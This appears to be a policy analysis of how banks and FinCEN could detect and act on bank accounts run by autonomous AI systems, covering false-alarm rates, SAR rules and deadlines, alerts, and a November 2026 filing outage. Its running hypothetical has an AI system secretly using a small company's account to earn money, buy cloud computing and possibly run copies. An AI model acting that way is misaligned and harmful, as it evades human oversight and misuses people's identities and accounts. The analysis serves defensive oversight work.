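As more people use agents, some warning signs will also become less useful. If an agent runs in a data centre in Oregon and its user lives in Ohio, her bank may see logins to one account from two distant places. Banks could learn to ignore this pattern, but then they would also ignore it when an agent was logging in without the user's knowledge.

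FATF also warns that criminals could use AI to make illegal payments resemble normal business. That would weaken any method that relies on spotting unusual payments, whether the AI system was working for criminals or acting for itself.

### A thousand accounts among 500 million

Even a very good test would produce mostly false alarms if AI-controlled accounts were rare. As an invented example, suppose banks hold 500 million accounts and AI-controlled actors use 1,000 of them. A test flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

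| | Accounts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-controlled | 1,000 | 900 |
| All others | 499,999,000 | 4,999,990 |
| Total | 500,000,000 | 5,000,890 |

Only about one alert in 5,600 would be true. The five million false alarms would equal nearly a third of the 16 million alerts that 19 large American banks reviewed in 2017.

Catching the last 10% of the AI-controlled accounts would add only 100 true alerts. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half the alerts to be correct, the test could wrongly flag at most one in about 555,000 ordinary accounts.

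This difficulty is smaller in published tests because their data contain much more crime. In *AMLNet* (2025), a synthetic set of about 1.09 million transactions, 0.16% are laundering. AI-controlled accounts in the example are 800 times rarer than that. On AMLNet's data, about one in eight flags would be correct for a test with the same 90% and 1% rates.

A second test could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and examined only the accounts the first had flagged, it would keep 810 of the 900 true alerts and about 50,000 of the false ones. One alert in 63 would then be correct. This calculation assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both would probably flag an honest company with strange payments.

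The example overstates how much staff time would be wasted, because a bank wouldn't look for AI control alone. Many of the accounts that turned out to have human owners might still involve fraud or money laundering.

In another respect it is generous, because it counts an alert as a success even if the analyst who reviews the alert never realises that an AI system is involved. For example, an analyst might see a design company's sales rising, ask for invoices, receive genuine ones and close the alert. No published study has measured how often an analyst would recognise AI control, and the 90% detection rate is a guess.

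### Whether the bank would have to report it

If the analyst finds out that software runs the account, that alone would not require a SAR. The legal grounds for a report concern crime, evasion of the reporting rules and payments with no reasonable explanation. They do not mention automation, and if they did, banks would have to report millions of people who let an agent shop for them. British law is similar, because the laundering offences behind its reporting duty concern the proceeds of crime.

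Some AI-controlled accounts would clearly qualify for a suspicious activity report. If the system had stolen the money, opened the account with forged documents or spent the owner's savings without permission, the bank would have good reason to suspect a crime. The bank would probably blame an unknown person, since it would have no evidence that an AI system was responsible.

The design company is a harder case. Its fees come from lawful work, but nine average payments would take it past the $5,000 reporting threshold. Whether the bank must report them then depends on whether they have a reasonable explanation, which the invoices seem to provide. But if the analyst phones the owner and the owner has never heard of these clients, the invoices no longer explain the payments, and the bank would have to report them even if it couldn't name a crime.

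A conversation with the owner may therefore reveal more than any comparison of payments, provided the bank is speaking to her and not an impersonator. FATF notes that criminals already use AI-generated voices to impersonate people to banks. The call would also achieve little if the owner knew about the AI system and had agreed to lend it her company's name, because she could confirm every invoice. She might have broken the law if she lied to the bank about who controlled the business, but the bank would first have to discover the lie.

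A bank that suspected an AI system of acting on its own would probably file a report even if the law didn't clearly require one, because the safe harbour from lawsuits covers voluntary reports and the incentives behind defensive filing would still apply. The law is therefore a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of noticing such an account.

Official guidance barely covers AI systems that act on their own. FATF discusses AI agents that move money through many accounts with minimal human oversight, but in all of its scenarios human criminals are using the agents. It treats AI with broad, human-like reasoning as theoretical, and is mainly concerned with how criminals would use it.

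FinCEN does not seem to have published guidance on AI agents that make payments. Its proposed rule of April 2026 discusses AI mainly as a tool for banks. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a bank's effective use of AI in monitoring would count in its favour when FinCEN considered enforcement. The proposal would also require banks to update their risk assessments promptly when new services or types of customer significantly change their risks. Each bank would decide whether that duty covers accounts run by AI agents.

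The industry has concentrated on problems other than detecting accounts run by AI systems. The Consumer Bankers Association, the main American trade group for retail banks, held a symposium on AI agents in autumn 2025, and the resulting paper, *Agentic AI Payments*, deals with consumer protection. In *Agentic Commerce*, Faquir and Werle (2025) warn that compliance frameworks may not be ready for purchases by AI agents.

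Without changing the law, FinCEN could make any reports of suspected AI control easier to find by asking firms to include a set phrase in them, as it did for human smuggling.

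## Whether a report would lead to action in time

Suppose the Ohio bank does become suspicious of the design company. On 1 March an analyst phones the owner, who has never heard of the clients paying her company, and the bank decides to file a SAR. The AI system keeps earning about $59,000 a month through the account and spending it on cloud computing.

### How much could happen before the deadline

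The bank knows only that someone other than the owner is using the account. If it can't name a suspect, it has 60 days to file instead of 30. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, under the optional timetable for repeat reports, the next report is due by day 150 if the bank has a suspect, and possibly a month later if it doesn't.

| | Bank has a suspect | Bank has no suspect |
|---|---|---|
| First report due | 31 March | 30 April |
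| Company's income from 1 March until then | $59,000 | $118,000 |
| Repeat report due | 29 July | 28 August |
| Company's income from 1 March until then | $295,000 | $354,000 |

These are the latest dates the rules allow, and a bank could file as soon as the next day. But the table starts on the day the bank learned something was wrong, which could be weeks or months after the AI system took over the account.

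Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* explains that guidance from 2012 let firms combine 90 days of continuing activity into one report, to spare them from filing on every new event. FinCEN did not design this repeat timetable for speed, and a bank that drops it and uses the ordinary deadlines might tell the authorities sooner. If the bank noticed new suspicious payments on 5 April, it would have to report them by 5 May instead of late July.

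Filing a SAR does not freeze any money, and nobody has to read it. Even if an agent read the report about the company on the day it arrived and went straight to court, she could freeze only the money left in the account. The company would already have used the computing it had paid for.

A bank can get attention faster by calling law enforcement or FinCEN's hotline for urgent reports. But the bank in this example may not think the case is urgent, because it has found a small company with real invoices and a confused owner, and it doesn't know that an AI system is involved.

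A bank in Leeds that suspected the money came from crime would have to hold a payment while it waited for consent, and the UKFIU decides such requests in 2.8 days on average. The hold would come early enough to stop the next payment to a cloud provider, but if no police force wanted the case, the payment would probably go ahead within about a week.

### How FinCEN makes a new threat searchable

An investigator looking for AI-controlled accounts in general would have no company name to search for and would need another way to find reports about them. To make reports on a topic easier to find, FinCEN usually publishes an alert that lists warning signs and asks firms to include a set phrase in their reports, as it did for human smuggling.

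On 13 November 2024, FinCEN issued such an alert about deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to seem real. It had noticed reports about them increasing since 2023. Many of these reports described criminals who altered or invented identity documents to get past a bank's checks. FinCEN asked firms to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in the report's narrative and in a separate field for notes to the agency.

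One warning sign in the alert is a customer who blames technical glitches during a live identity check and asks to communicate another way, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*. Another is a photo that matches an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Others apply to fraud in general, such as a new account that suddenly sends large sums to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges.

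FinCEN does not seem to have published how many reports have used the deepfake phrase, so it's hard to say how well the alert worked. There is more evidence for the human smuggling alert, which helped analysts collect 67,540 reports. They published their study three years after FinCEN first asked for the phrase, though investigators could search for it in the meantime.

No FinCEN alert seems to cover AI systems that act on their own. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN published 12 alerts, advisories, notices and trend analyses, on subjects including sextortion, Iranian oil smuggling and fentanyl. The one on deepfakes comes closest, but it is about people who use AI to commit fraud.

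A bank might still use the deepfake phrase in its report if an AI system had opened an account with forged documents. An analyst would then have to separate that report from those about human fraudsters. The phrase would not fit the design company, because its owner is real and passed the bank's identity check honestly.

FinCEN issued its deepfake alert somewhere between 10 and 23 months after banks' reports of deepfakes began to increase. If bank analysts don't recognise AI control, FinCEN won't receive a similar increase in reports to respond to. It would have to write the alert first, using warning signs drawn from laboratory tests and from what AI companies know about their own systems. Publishing a phrase is easy, but if the warning signs are vague, banks could file thousands of defensive reports about people who use software to shop for them.

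### When a victim complains

American authorities can move much faster when someone reports a theft. Under FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, law enforcement agencies refer cases of online fraud to FinCEN, which quickly shares financial intelligence with its counterparts abroad so they can help hold the money. In fiscal 2025, the programme received 392 referrals covering 815 transactions.

| Rapid Response Program | Fiscal 2025 | Since 2015 |
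|---|---|---|
| Reported stolen | $362.6 million | n/a |
| Frozen | $182.2 million | $1.76 billion |
| Returned to victims | $95.5 million | $991 million |

Half of the money that victims reported could therefore still be frozen when FinCEN's partners acted, and victims got back about 26% of the total that year. FinCEN does not say how long the freezes took, but stolen money usually moves on quickly, so it would be hard to freeze half of it with a process that took a month.

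The programme handles only a few large cases. The average referral was worth about $925,000, and FinCEN received one for roughly every 12,000 SARs. The programme may also take on the cases it is most likely to succeed in, so the same effort might recover a much smaller share of ordinary thefts.

Someone who knows that money is missing has to start the process. About half of the frozen money, $91 million, came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive and persuades a company to pay the wrong account. Another $39.9 million came from investment fraud, $21.1 million from account takeovers and $18.6 million from phone scams. In each type of fraud, someone eventually notices the loss and calls the bank or the police.

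An AI system that stole its money would create the same kind of victim, so the programme might be effective against it. The design company's clients, however, received the drawings they paid for. The owner has the best reason to complain, since someone is using her company without permission, but she hasn't lost any money that she knows of. She might not learn about the use of her company until her accountant asks about the extra income at tax time.

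Even then, her complaint might not fit the programme, which recovers stolen funds and works through intelligence units abroad. She would be reporting income she didn't expect and payments to a cloud provider that may be in the same country.

### The filing outage of November 2026

Many firms send reports to FinCEN in automated batches through a service called Secure Data Transfer Mode (SDTM). According to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026), these submissions stopped on 18 November 2026, and FinCEN posted a notice about the disruption two days later. On 24 November, FinCEN announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to "a limited subset of its systems" and that it had taken some of them offline. It has not said whether the intrusion caused the outage.

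The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency joined the investigation. FinCEN told Greig that investigators had so far found no evidence of a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act database (*Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, 2026).

FinCEN has also given firms that used the batch service on 18 November until 30 December to file reports due from 18 November to 29 December. Four banking regulators then promised on 25 November not to cite or punish banks for reports they missed because of the disruption, according to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026). The relief covers only filing, so firms still have to monitor payments.

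If the Ohio bank had detected the problem at the design company on 19 October, its report would have been due on 18 November. With the extension, it could have filed as late as 72 days after detection, by which time the company would have earned about $142,000. At the 2025 rate, firms would normally file around 550,000 SARs in the six weeks covered by the extension. FinCEN has not said how many of those come through the batch service, but the largest banks probably depend on it most.

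During the outage, FinCEN's filing website stayed up, though without some of its services, and its hotline was unaffected (Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). A bank could presumably still have sent a single urgent report. The outage does more harm to investigators who search the database. For several weeks, they may find nothing about a suspect whose bank has already written a report, and they would not know which reports were missing.

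### What banks can do without waiting

The quickest response to the design company can come from its bank, without the government. When the owner says she doesn't recognise the payments, the bank can lock the account that afternoon, and she can help it remove whoever else has access. In a September 2026 joint statement on SAR confidentiality, published by the federal credit union regulator (NCUA, 2026), regulators confirm that a bank may ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of funds, and may decline a transaction.

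Banks can stop a payment without a SAR and file the report after they have dealt with the account, which is a strong answer to the complaint that SARs are slow. In the ABLV case, some American banks had closed the Latvian bank's accounts before FinCEN acted.

But a bank has less reason to act if the owner approves of what the AI system is doing, or says she does, because the business then looks lawful and the customer wants to keep her account. American regulators have also been criticising banks for turning customers away. Compliance Week's *OCC report on ‘debanking’ at nine largest US banks* (2026) says that in October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, accused the nine largest of denying services because of customers' political, social or religious views or their lawful activities. That criticism might make a bank hesitate to close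 an account solely on the grounds that software runs the business, though it would not prevent the bank from locking an account that a stranger had taken over.

Closing one account also does little to an AI system that has others. In July 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation encouraged banks to use FinCEN's broader legal protection for sharing information about fraud (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*). The Ohio bank could use that protection to warn other banks if it suspected fraud, but it could not be as sure that the protection applied if it suspected only that software was acting without permission.

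The companies best placed to switch the system off are probably its developer and its cloud provider. Neither can search FinCEN's database, and the bank is not allowed to tell them about a SAR. But the joint statement allows banks to discuss the underlying facts with third parties, including the dates, amounts and parties to a transaction. SAR secrecy would therefore not stop the Ohio bank from asking the cloud provider who had opened the account that the design company was paying for. Other privacy laws might prevent this, and the bank would first need to suspect that the answer mattered.

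### Software that reads every report

AI could read reports as soon as they arrive, but reading alone was never the main obstacle. At five minutes each, reading the 4.8 million SARs that firms filed in fiscal 2025 would take 400,000 hours, or a year's work for about 220 full-time staff. That is a lot of people for one agency but not many for a country. Investigating what they found would take far more people.

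Software is more useful for connecting reports. Suppose three banks each report a different small company whose owner doesn't recognise its clients, and all three companies pay the same cloud account. An investigator reading only one report would see a minor case of account misuse. Software that compared all three might detect the shared account, or a shared IP address in the form's optional technical fields, and link the reports within a day of the last filing.

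The German financial intelligence unit and FinCEN already use software to sort reports, but neither seems to have published how many important reports its software misses. The FBI's automatic matching helps only if the FBI already has a case.

False alarms would be a smaller problem in a search of these reports than in a search of every bank account, because banks have already filtered out most accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that firms file 100 reports in a year on accounts that AI systems control, and that software flags 90 of them along with 1% of the other 4.8 million reports. That would produce about 48,000 false leads, and roughly one lead in 530 would be correct. This is about ten times better than the one in 5,600 from the earlier example of testing all accounts, but the number of leads would still far exceed the roughly 2,500 investigations that IRS-CI opens each year. If the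 false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, there would be about 480 false leads and one lead in six would be correct, which a small team could handle.

The software would still depend on what the bank wrote. If the bank wrote that an unknown person had taken over the account, the report would look like thousands of others about account takeovers. A bank that noted payments at every hour of the day, or dozens of jobs under way at once, would give the software more information to distinguish its report from the others.

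A report also leads to action only if someone chooses to pursue it. A busy SAR review team or a prosecutor would probably not want a case with satisfied clients, no missing money and no human suspect. Congress or the Treasury could make one agency responsible for such reports before the first one arrives, which would probably save more time than reading the reports faster.

### Reconstructing the money later

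SARs are better suited to finding out afterwards what an AI-controlled actor did. Suppose that in November, eight months after the analyst's phone call, the system's developer discovers records of unauthorised activity that mention the design company. The developer calls the FBI, and an agent searches for the company's name and finds the bank's report, which lists the account number, the dates and amounts of the payments, and the owner's denial that she knew about them.

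She could use the bank's supporting documents to work out how much the system earned and which companies it paid. If the Ohio bank had closed the alert without filing a report, she might find nothing, and she might lack the evidence of money laundering or terrorism needed to send a request to thousands of banks.

This work can also help stop a system that is still running. If the company had paid two cloud providers and the developer knew about only one, the agent could use the bank's records to find the other, where a copy might still be operating. She could do this within days of the developer's call, although the bank had known about the payments since March.
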